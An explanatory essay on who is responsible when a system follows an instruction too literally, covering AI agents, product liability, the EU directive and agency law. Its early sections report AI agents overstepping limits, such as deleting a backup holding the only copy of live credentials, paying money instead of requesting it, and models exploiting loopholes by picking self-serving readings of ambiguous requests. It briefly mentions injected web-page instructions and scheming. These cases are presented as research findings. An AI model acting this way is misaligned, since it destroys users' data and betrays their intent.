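# When a system's literal compliance stops being the user's responsibility

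## What is literal compliance, and who could be responsible for it?

Literal compliance is a failure in which a system follows the literal wording of an instruction, although the person who gave it meant something else. When a simple tool does this, most people hold the user responsible, because the user should have known how the tool works. That position is harder to defend when a system can infer what the user probably wanted, ask when it cannot tell, and act on its own. Responsibility may then shift to the developer (the organisation that trained the model or built the product around it) or to the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use and sets its permissions). Lawyers, philosophers and AI companies disagree about when responsibility shifts and on what grounds.

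### One instruction, three systems

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives an example in which the instruction is "clean up my desktop" and every file on the desktop is gone afterward.

Suppose first that the user once wrote a one-line script that deletes everything in the desktop folder, saved it as "clean up my desktop", and now runs it. Nobody else had any say in what that command would do, and the script cannot distinguish a half-finished thesis from an old download. If the user forgot that the thesis was there, it is hard to see who else could be responsible for its loss.

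Now suppose the user says the same words to a voice assistant with fixed commands. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill*, a guide for people who build Alexa voice apps, describes how the builder lists the actions an app can perform and supplies sample phrases for each one. If a builder has mapped "clean up my desktop" to "delete everything", the phrase will delete everything. The user could perhaps have checked the list of commands, but did not choose the mapping and had some reason to expect a different one. On a Mac, Clean Up is a menu command that realigns the icons, as Apple's *Align and resize items in icon view on Mac* explains. Some of the blame now seems to belong to whoever mapped such a mild phrase to a destructive action.

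The third system is a general AI agent, a program built around a language model that can open folders, read files and run commands. It has no list of phrases to look up. The agent reads the folder, finds a tax return, some photographs and a document that the user edited an hour ago, and deletes everything. The file names alone were strong evidence that the user did not want this, and the agent could have asked. The user gave the same four-word instruction and again ended up with an empty desktop, but anyone who calls the user careless now has to justify it.

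People seem to blame the user less and the AI more when the AI chooses the means. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average rating was 86.7 for the user and 47.4 for the AI. When the user had only asked the system to make money and the system chose to hack, the user's average fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7. The averages were almost the same when the system also chose the goal (49.4 and 73.2).

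These results are only loosely comparable to the desktop case. The user with a blame score of 86.7 had ordered a crime, so some of that blame was presumably for bad intent, which a person running a delete script doesn't have. Even the user who made an innocent request scored about 50.

### Literal compliance and its neighbours

"The AI did the wrong thing" covers several different failures, and the excuses available to each party depend on which one occurred.

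In Emory University's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, researchers ask a system for a railway network with the lowest possible risk of collisions, and it halts all the trains. Emory names neither the researchers nor the system, so the story is best read as a parable. It is a pure case of literal compliance, because the result satisfies the request as worded. But calling it that doesn't explain why the system took the words that way. The delete script had no alternative, though a language model may have had one. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes experiments that gave models a goal that conflicted with the user's, such as keeping as many rings as possible, along with a requirement to comply with the user. The models sometimes chose the less likely reading of an ambiguous request because it served their own goal, for instance by treating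 "some" as "one". The user sees the same result whether a system cannot recognize the intended meaning or sidesteps it.

Overreach means taking a step that the instruction neither stated nor implied, usually in pursuit of the instruction's goal. An agent asked to tidy the desktop overreaches if it also empties the Documents folder because that looked messy. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested for this by having a simulated user ask a coding agent only "how" and "why" questions, such as how to deploy a program, and checking whether the agent started changing things. All three models they tested sometimes did, Kimi K3 about twice as often as the next-highest model. Lim and Neo distinguish overreach, in which the agent is trying to help, from scheming, in which a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's. Across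 all their scenarios the problem was mostly mild, with about seven runs in ten getting the lowest score on a ten-point scale.

Overreach and literal compliance are not always easy to tell apart. In a test similar to the desktop example, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were trash, two belonged to a project, and the fifth was a backup holding the only copy of some live passwords and keys. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five, and agents have destroyed real company databases in a similar way. Qu and colleagues call this a failure of authorisation, since the agent was capable of the task and did remove the trash. They count an action as out of bounds if the request did not authorise it "explicitly or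 implicitly", so the judgement depends largely on what the request implied. If "tidy" can mean "empty", the agent complied literally and the user's wording is partly responsible. If it cannot, the agent overreached and the wording is much less of an excuse. A developer facing a claim will prefer the first interpretation, and a user will prefer the second.

In an execution error, the system understands the task but carries it out wrongly. For example, an agent reasonably decides to move old files into an archive folder, but gets the folder's path wrong and overwrites them. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to "request $30 from Daniel" and instead pays him $30. This is an execution error if the agent understood who was to pay whom but called the wrong function, and a misunderstanding if it misread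 the request. Neither mistake can reasonably be blamed on the user's wording.

OpenAI makes the same distinction and classes misunderstandings as "misaligned goals". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, approves of the distinction but finds "misaligned goals" too broad a category. The category is too broad for assigning blame, because it covers both the emptied desktop and an agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, where the obvious culprit is a stranger who is neither user nor developer.

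"Underspecified" describes the instruction, not the system's conduct. An instruction is underspecified if, even in context, it leaves open which of several actions the user wants. She and her colleagues give the case of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request for payment, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or reporting back, and the agent pays it. They distinguish underspecification from ambiguity, which is a property of language, because the same instruction can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. "Clean up my desktop" is clear enough from someone who told the agent a minute ago that everything there is junk. Calling an instruction underspecified therefore does not yet establish that the user is at fault. Either the user should have added a few words or the system should have asked a clarifying question to settle what the user wanted before acting.

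People worried about machines following instructions too literally long before machines could take orders in plain English. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, author of *Cybernetics*, illustrates the worry with stories about magic. In one, the sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. Wiener also cites the genie and the fisherman from the *Arabian Nights*, which fits less well because that genie means harm from the start. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles he cannot sell. When a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, he warned, people had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". That puts the burden on whoever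 states the purpose, which was reasonable for machines that had no other access to it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", another of Wiener's examples, a man wishes for £200 and receives it because factory machinery has killed his son. The company sends the money as consolation, without admitting responsibility.

### Four senses of responsibility

The company in that story pays and accepts no blame, although its machinery plainly caused the death. The word "responsible" has several senses that often, but not always, apply together. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Johnson retells in *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, because that was his job. He was responsible for losing the ship, because his drinking caused the loss, though he insisted that the winter storms were responsible. The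 courts held him responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme to AI, and their four senses fit the desktop well.

Causing the outcome is the weakest sense of responsibility. On their test, a party is responsible in this sense if its contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result, even if it was not the main cause. The user who gave the instruction meets this test in all three versions, and whoever built the voice command or the agent meets it in the version that involves their product. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* points out that even a faulty gasket can be responsible for a breakdown. Showing that the user's words caused the loss therefore does little to show that the user is responsible in any stronger sense.

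To deserve blame, according to Porter and colleagues, a person must also have been able to choose otherwise, have been reasonably able to foresee the consequences, and have fallen short of a duty or of the care that others can expect. The person who wrote the delete script could hardly have failed to foresee what it would do. The agent's user can more plausibly plead ignorance, but that plea may weaken as more people learn that agents delete things.

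Someone may owe compensation without deserving blame. Johnson's example is a company that must pay for harm from a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. The sources differ on whether the payer must at least have caused the harm. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their work, allows that a party can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm. The usual case is an employer who pays for an employee's wrong. The employee still caused the harm, so the sources differ less than they seem to. But it is unclear whether a deployer could be vicariously responsible for an agent in the same way, because no legal system treats the agent as a person who can commit a wrong.

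The remaining sense of responsibility looks forward and concerns whose job it was to prevent the loss. That job can be split, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, where the doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drugs and the patient for taking them correctly. In the desktop case, the developer could build the agent to move files to the trash instead of erasing them outright, or add an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person to agree. The deployer could withhold permission to delete. The user could keep a backup and spell out the limits. In Qu and colleagues' paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was allowed to touch, but it did so in 17.1% of them when they removed that statement. This is some support for giving users the job, but Porter and colleagues require that a job be achievable for the person who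 has it. A user can easily name one file to spare but would struggle to foresee every way an agent might interpret "clean up".

### What "the system is responsible" can mean

People who call the system responsible for the empty desktop may mean that it should have handled the folder as a competent assistant would have. They may instead mean that the developer or deployer is accountable for the loss. The first claim can be true when the second is false, for example if a user switched off every safeguard after a clear warning.

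Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot be morally or legally responsible, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. An inquiry that finds the system at fault therefore also has to examine people and institutions. Carro and Lagnado's participants were willing to blame the AI itself, but when the story also included a developer who had skipped safety tests, they rated the developer as a major cause too. Their ratings of the user dropped, and their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

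Which organisation has to answer depends on the set-up. If an employer installs an agent on office laptops and lets it delete files, the employer is the deployer, the company that built the agent is the developer, and the employee who types the instruction is the user. Someone who installs the same agent at home and grants it full access is user and deployer at once. (OpenAI's own rules use "developer" for a customer who builds on its models, which is a different sense.)

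Porter and colleagues see two ways this sorting can go wrong. Companies can hide behind the machine's complexity and independence, or the nearest human can become what some writers call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that began further up the chain. With a personal agent, the nearest human is usually the user, and approval steps can make the user look guiltier than the facts warrant. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. In the group that wrote its own standing rules, 148 steps that the agent proposed outside the assigned task went ahead, 133 of them after the participant clicked to approve.

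## When is the user of an ordinary tool responsible for what it does?

A user bears the whole loss when the tool was reasonably safe and the user was careless or just unlucky. If the tool was defective, its maker owes compensation, and a careless user usually gets less rather than nothing. American courts developed these rules over more than a century of cases about poisons, bottles, machines and cars, and they are less favourable to makers than the phrase "user error" suggests.

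In one of the earliest cases, *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a medicine dealer's business labelled a jar of belladonna, a poison, as extract of dandelion. A woman got it through a local druggist, took it as medicine and fell gravely ill. At that time people rarely had a claim against a maker they had no contract with, but New York's highest court allowed this claim because mislabelled poison so plainly endangers life. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), the same court extended the idea to cars and, in effect, to anything dangerous if carelessly made.

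### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized case law in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many state courts follow. The *Restatement* sorts product defects into three kinds.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a waitress was putting bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. She could not show what the bottler had done wrong, but California's Supreme Court upheld her award because sound bottles do not normally explode.

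Software doesn't fit this category well because every copy is the same. A user could argue that a developer's published rules are the intended design, and that a model departs from that design when it fails to follow the obvious meaning of a request. The developer would reply that the model runs exactly as trained, so any fault is in the design.

Under the Institute's definition, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Some states also look at what ordinary consumers expect. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a worker jumped from a loader on uneven ground when its load shifted, and falling lumber hit him. The jury found for the maker after the judge told it to consider only the loader's "intended use". California's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that a design is defective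 if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Misreading an instruction would most naturally count as a design defect, even in a simple machine. An ordinary consumer would not expect the voice assistant in the desktop example to delete everything, and a better mapping from commands to actions would cost almost nothing.

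A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985) was a dispute about the wording of a warning. The booklet that came with a contraceptive pill warned of potentially fatal blood clots but never used the word "stroke", and the plaintiff had a stroke. The highest court in Massachusetts restored a jury's verdict that the warning was inadequate. By the same reasoning, "this command modifies files" may not be an adequate warning for a command that permanently erases them.

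### When the user makes a mistake

Makers have to plan for some misuse. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, although the tyre had a label warning never to do so, with a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. The tyre exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld an award against the maker, because a safer design was available and makers can foresee that people will overlook or ignore labels. A warning does not excuse a maker who could reasonably have removed the danger. This is relevant to AI products, which often carry a notice that the system can make mistakes.

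New York courts used to reject claims of defective design if the user could plainly see the hazard, but they dropped that rule in *Micallef v. Miehle* (1976). A printer who knew the risk had tried to wipe a speck from the plate of a running press, and the machine caught his hand. Printers commonly did this because stopping the press meant hours of delay. The court held that the obviousness of a danger is one factor in judging the design and the user's conduct, not a complete defence. That factor still weighs heavily against a user who presses a delete key, but less against one who gives an instruction as mild as "clean up".

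A user's own carelessness usually reduces what they can recover from the maker. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died after his car hit a barrier and the door flew open, and his family blamed a badly designed latch. General Motors pointed out that he had not used his seat belt or locked the door, and had been drinking. California's Supreme Court held that juries should reduce the award by the injured person's share of the fault, even where the maker is liable without having been negligent. A user who is 40% to blame for a $500 loss would recover $300. Some states award nothing once the user's share reaches or passes half, depending on the state.

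None of this helps a user whose tool had no defect. A kitchen knife's ability to cut a finger is not a defect, because a useful knife has to be that sharp. The person in the desktop example had no maker to sue because they wrote the one-line delete script themselves.

### Building what the buyer asked for

Some makers can argue that they built what the customer ordered, a defence that sounds a lot like literal compliance. *Ryan v. Feeney & Sheehan* (1924) arose from the collapse of a canopy that a builder had put up according to the customer's plans. New York's highest court held that a builder may rely on such plans unless they are so obviously defective that a builder of ordinary prudence would realise the work was dangerous. The builder therefore does not have to redo the engineer's calculations.

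The US Supreme Court clarified a related defence for military suppliers in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash at sea, and his father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward against the water. The court held that a supplier escapes liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

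An instruction to an AI system may be too vague to count as a specification. "Permanently delete every file in this folder" might be precise enough, but "Clean up my desktop" states a goal and leaves the method open, so whoever chose deletion can hardly say that the user specified it. Even when the instruction is precise, the exception in *Ryan* depends on what a competent builder would have noticed, and a one-line script has no ability to notice problems.

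The comparison has a more basic weakness, though, because the developer designed the agent before the user typed anything. In product law, the user's instruction is therefore a use of the product, not an order for one. The defence fits better between companies. If a deployer orders an agent for its staff and insists on no approval steps, the developer can say that it built what the deployer wanted, unless the danger was so obvious that the developer should have refused or at least warned the deployer.

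### What a one-second confirmation is worth

Courts often decide design cases by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Under his formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Many courts reason similarly about alternative designs, usually without exact figures.

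Suppose people use a program's delete function a million times a year. One use in 10,000 is a mistake, and each mistake costs $500, so the yearly loss is $50,000. A confirmation prompt that takes one second to answer would prevent half of the mistakes and save $25,000. Answering it a million times would take about 278 hours, which at $30 an hour costs about $8,300. The prompt saves about three times what it costs, so a maker who left it out would struggle to defend the design.

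With the other figures unchanged, the prompt stops being worthwhile if it takes more than three seconds, if fewer than one use in 30,000 is a mistake, or if it prevents fewer than one mistake in six. The share of mistakes it prevents is the most doubtful figure, because people who see the same question all day tend to click yes, as in Yan's simulation.

The calculation also leaves out other designs. If the program moved deleted files to the trash and users recovered nine in ten of those deleted by mistake, this would save $45,000 without slowing anyone down. Adding a confirmation prompt could then save at most $2,500 of the remaining $5,000 and would still cost $8,300, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Whether a missing prompt is a defect therefore depends on what other safeguards the maker built in.

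The $500 average may combine many trivial losses with one irreplaceable thesis. A prompt would take seconds from everybody, but without one a hundred people bear the losses, and the thesis writer gets nothing back from the time other users save. The calculation also leaves out the programmer's time, though this is probably small for a simple prompt.

### Does American law count lost files as a loss?

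The sum counts $500 of lost work as harm, but American product liability law may not. Courts developed these rules for injured people and damaged property. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on several supertankers had damaged only themselves, and the US Supreme Court held that the ships' charterers had no product liability claim for repairs and lost income. Contract law governs such losses. A user who lost files would have to show that the files are property separate from the product.

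It is uncertain whether losing data counts as physical damage to property. The closest court decisions concern insurance policies, and they conflict. A federal court in Arizona decided in 2000 that a company that lost data in a power cut had suffered physical damage, but a federal appeals court held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that data and software were not "tangible property" under the policy.

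For businesses, the contract often decides who bears the loss. In *Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company submitted a bid that was $1.95 million too low because of a bug in its bidding software. The Washington Supreme Court enforced a licence term that limited the software company's liability to the price of the program. So an American user with a convincing argument that a design defect made a tool misread an instruction may still recover very little.

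### The Garcia order and California's bar on blaming the AI

Before a court can reach any of this, it has to accept that an AI system is a product. The best-known ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app, along with Google and others, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with its chatbots. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let most of the case go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Google remained in the case, partly because it had allegedly supplied components. Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First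 Amendment.

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. No jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court reviewed the order, so it is only one trial judge's ruling on what a plaintiff may try to prove. Its reasoning could help the owner of an emptied desktop, since deleting a file expresses no idea and looks more like a machine's operation. But *Garcia* concerned a death and did not involve a complaint that the app misread an instruction, so the order does not resolve the question of lost data.

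In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) bases a scenario on the *Garcia* complaint, with a system that drifts away from anything its user asked for. When a person controls the system step by step, as with a calculator or a search engine, Yao would still apply ordinary defect and warning law. The dispute is about systems that choose the steps themselves, and lawyers have proposed several ways to extend the existing doctrines to them.

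The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has applied since 1 January 2026. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that other people were at fault.

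A developer in California therefore cannot defend against a claim over lost files by saying that the agent decided to delete them. It can still argue that the user's words caused the loss, or that nobody could have foreseen such an odd reading of them. It can also blame the user. Under the state's general negligence rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in its analysis of the bill, people are responsible for carelessly injuring others except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on "willfully or by want of ordinary care".

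The statute does not define a defect or add any new kind of compensable loss, so the law treats a misread instruction and a lost spreadsheet as it did before. Yao points out that the statute also leaves open how to divide responsibility between user and developer. It can also work against users. Because it covers anyone who "used" the AI, someone whose agent wipes a neighbour's files cannot plead that the agent acted alone.

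### Europe's new product law

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, deals directly with deleted files and replaces a law from 1985. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. The developer counts as a manufacturer and is liable even without being at fault. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially, which could matter to people who run an open-source agent at home.

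A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and listing every conceivable side effect does not make a defective product safe. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the recitals (the explanatory notes that precede the articles) extend to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration. Giving an agent a hurried, vague instruction would seem to count as such misuse. Courts must also consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that results.

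Misreading an instruction could be a defect on this test only if it makes the agent unsafe, because one recital makes safety the standard and expressly rejects fitness for use. An agent that sorts photographs into unhelpful folders is unfit for use but hardly unsafe. Permanently erasing the photographs is more likely to show a defect, because the directive lists the destruction of data as a kind of damage and people are presumably entitled to expect some protection against it. A user could not win merely by showing that a rival's agent would have understood the request, since the existence of a better product does not by itself make another one defective.

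The rules on evidence may matter as much as the definition, because a user rarely knows why a model did what it did. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. Courts also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. The recital gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, much like the waitress's in *Escola*. But a developer would surely argue that a model that empties a desktop on request has not obviously malfunctioned.

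Manufacturers have defences that resemble the American ones. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user was also at fault. But an outsider's act does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes, so a developer whose agent was unsafely vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in a web page could not reduce its liability by blaming the stranger who wrote them. Component makers also have a defence for building to order, but it does not cover instructions from the consumer. A company that supplies a model for somebody else's agent can escape liability if the defect came from that agent's design or from instructions given by the agent's maker.

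The compensation rules list "digital files deleted from a hard drive" as an example of what a manufacturer may have to pay for. The user gets nothing for files that can be recovered at no cost, for instance from a backup. The law also protects only natural persons, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses them privately. It therefore covers a family's holiday pictures but not a wedding photographer's client folder. Physical property used for both work and home, such as a laptop, is still covered.

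Money lost without any such damage doesn't count either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves the losses of its AI agent with the customer. Where the directive does apply, no contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a clause like the one in *Mortenson* would have no effect against a consumer. Small claims also become easier because the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

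### When the European rules start, and what the EU dropped

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. *Liability for defective products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, still gives the uncorrected wording, "after 9 December 2026". Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but they can count as new if they are substantially modified, including by a software update or an AI system's continued learning. The date of first release may therefore soon matter little for agents that change every few months.

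A directive sets out the law that member states must make, and a consumer generally cannot rely on it against a company until the state has made that law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so by late summer 2026. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

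*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release welcoming the vote, reports that Germany's parliament passed its product liability law in October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) tells German readers that from 9 December they can claim for lost data. Austrians will probably have to wait. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found that their government had still not put a bill before parliament.

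States have little freedom to change the substance of the rules, but they can choose whether to allow one defence that could matter here. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might use this defence for a strange misreading that no test had revealed. Reed Smith notes that Finland does not allow the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

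In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the file, records the proposal's formal withdrawal in October 2025. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) quotes the Commission's stated reason as "No foreseeable agreement".

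That proposal did not deal with defects, so it would not have made misreading an instruction one. A claimant would still have had to prove that a developer or deployer fell short of some duty. But businesses as well as consumers could have used it, and it covered any loss that national law compensates, so it might have helped some of the people whom the product directive leaves out.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the Commission's withdrawn proposal on AI liability. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, whereas the centre-right's Arba Kokalari considers the AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, sufficient (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and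 said that the AI Act and the product directive already cover parts of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objected that fines under it can punish a company without compensating anyone. The wedding photographer with the empty client folder would have to rely on the contract with the agent's supplier, or prove fault under national law without the presumption that the Commission had proposed.

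## What do people who carry out instructions owe to those who give them?

If the wedding photographer had asked a human assistant to clean up the client folder, a court would probably be reluctant to excuse the assistant for erasing everything just because the wording allowed it. People who act on instructions generally have to follow what an instruction reasonably means, and to ask when it is plainly unclear and asking is easy. They usually have no duty to question a clear instruction just because it looks unwise. Courts developed these rules for people, who can understand what they are told, so the rules are the nearest legal model for a system that can infer what a user wants.

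### What an agent may assume

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), both must consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done.

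Section 2.02 of the same *Restatement*, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, sets out when an agent's interpretation is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning governs. Otherwise the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of and the agent's fiduciary duty, which is roughly a duty to put the principal's interests first.

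This leaves agents little room to rely on an instruction's literal wording. An assistant who knows that this photographer says "clean up" to mean "archive" cannot use the dictionary definition as a defense. Even an assistant who doesn't know this must notice that the folder holds last Saturday's wedding photos. The fiduciary duty also forbids agents from choosing an interpretation because it suits them. In the loophole experiments, some models read "some" as "one" because that served their own goal. A human agent who did the same would violate this duty.

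The section also limits overreach. An agent's authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act. In Open Casebook's example, an agent told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but may not sell a house.

In a harder example, an agent is buying first-edition gaming books for Paul. Paul doesn't know that the seller is someone who bullied him at school, and the seller's contract includes a clause that sends any claims about the bullying to arbitration. The agent has authority to buy the books but not to sign that contract, because no reasonable person would think that Paul's request covered giving up the right to a trial over something unrelated.

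The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko*, in which roofers opened packages of shingles that had contract terms printed on the outside. The court held that the terms applied to the homeowners who had hired the roofers, because authority to buy and install shingles included authority to accept the terms of purchase. By the same reasoning, a person asked to tidy a desktop may open files to see what they are, but isn't authorized to empty the Documents folder, because that is a separate job.

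Lawyers mostly use the idea of authority to decide whether a principal must honour a deal the agent made with someone else. The emptied desktop involves no such deal. But whether an agent followed an instruction also depends on what it reasonably meant, and much of the case law on that question concerns orders for goods.

### When the instruction could mean two things

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Ireland v Livingston* (1872). Livingston, a merchant, ordered 500 tons of sugar through agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter. The agents could find only about 400 tons within his price limit, so they shipped that. He refused it, saying he had ordered a single cargo of about 500 tons. The agents had understood that they could send the sugar in smaller lots.

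The Lords found for the agents. If an order has two reasonable meanings and the agent acts in good faith on one of them, the principal cannot reject the result by saying he meant the other. Livingston had written the order, and writing back to England to ask about it would have taken weeks.

Courts in other countries adopted the same approach. The Supreme Court of Colorado held in 1935 that the principal must bear any loss from an agent's reasonable interpretation of instructions. In a North Carolina case on case.law, an archive of American decisions, the instruction was "to sit in and plug for us" at a meeting of creditors. The court called the phrase ambiguous and let the jury accept the meaning that the people who followed it had given it in good faith.

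The High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906) shows how an approval step can fail to protect the principal. The agents' terms mentioned their principals' approval, but the court held that this could reasonably be read as letting the agents make provisional contracts, which would stand unless the principals objected. A jury could then infer from the principals' silence that they had agreed.

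Under these cases, the person who gave a vague instruction bears the consequences only if it was interpreted reasonably. A developer might find that encouraging, but later English judges have said that it may be unreasonable to choose between two meanings without asking.

In *European Asian Bank v Punjab & Sind Bank (No 2)* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted that an agent normally expects to act on instructions straight away. But he thought that if the ambiguity was obvious on the face of the document, it might well be right to ask the principal to clarify it first, "if time permits", especially given modern communications. Lord Leggatt was firmer in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), saying that a bank breaches its duty of care and exceeds its authority if it acts on a patently ambiguous instruction without trying to clarify it.

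The second point can be worth more to the customer than the first, because a bank cannot charge an unauthorised payment to the customer's account. The customer can therefore apparently get the payment back without proving that a question would have prevented the loss.

An AI agent can ask a clarifying question in seconds, so guessing is harder to excuse than it was for the sugar buyers. If the user has left it running overnight, the agent can often deal with the files that are clearly rubbish and leave the doubtful ones until morning. The sugar buyers did not have that option because the price was rising.

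### A clear instruction that the customer regretted

*Philipp* concerned a fraud, not an ambiguous instruction. In February 2018 a fraudster claiming to work for the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, contacted Dr Robin Philipp and persuaded him and his wife Fiona that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". One call appeared to come from the National Crime Agency's number and another from a police detective's mobile. When that detective visited the couple to warn them, they would not cooperate with her.

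Dr Philipp moved £950,000 from an investment account to his wife's account at Barclays. On 10 March the couple went to a branch, where she told the bank to send £400,000 to a company's account in the United Arab Emirates. On 13 March she did the same with £300,000 for a different company. Her husband falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the first company before. Barclays called her before each transfer, and each time she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead.

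The police alerted the bank on 16 March and it froze the account at once. Three days later Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000. When the bank refused, the couple rang its fraud department and claimed, again falsely, that they would lose a contract if the money did not go that day. They accepted that they were victims of fraud only after the detective's third visit, on 26 March, by which time they had lost £700,000, most of their life savings.

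Mrs Philipp sued, arguing that a bank must not carry out a payment instruction if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a fraudster has tricked the customer into giving it. A High Court judge dismissed the claim without a trial. The Court of Appeal thought that such a duty was possible in principle and that a trial should decide. In July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the duty did not exist.

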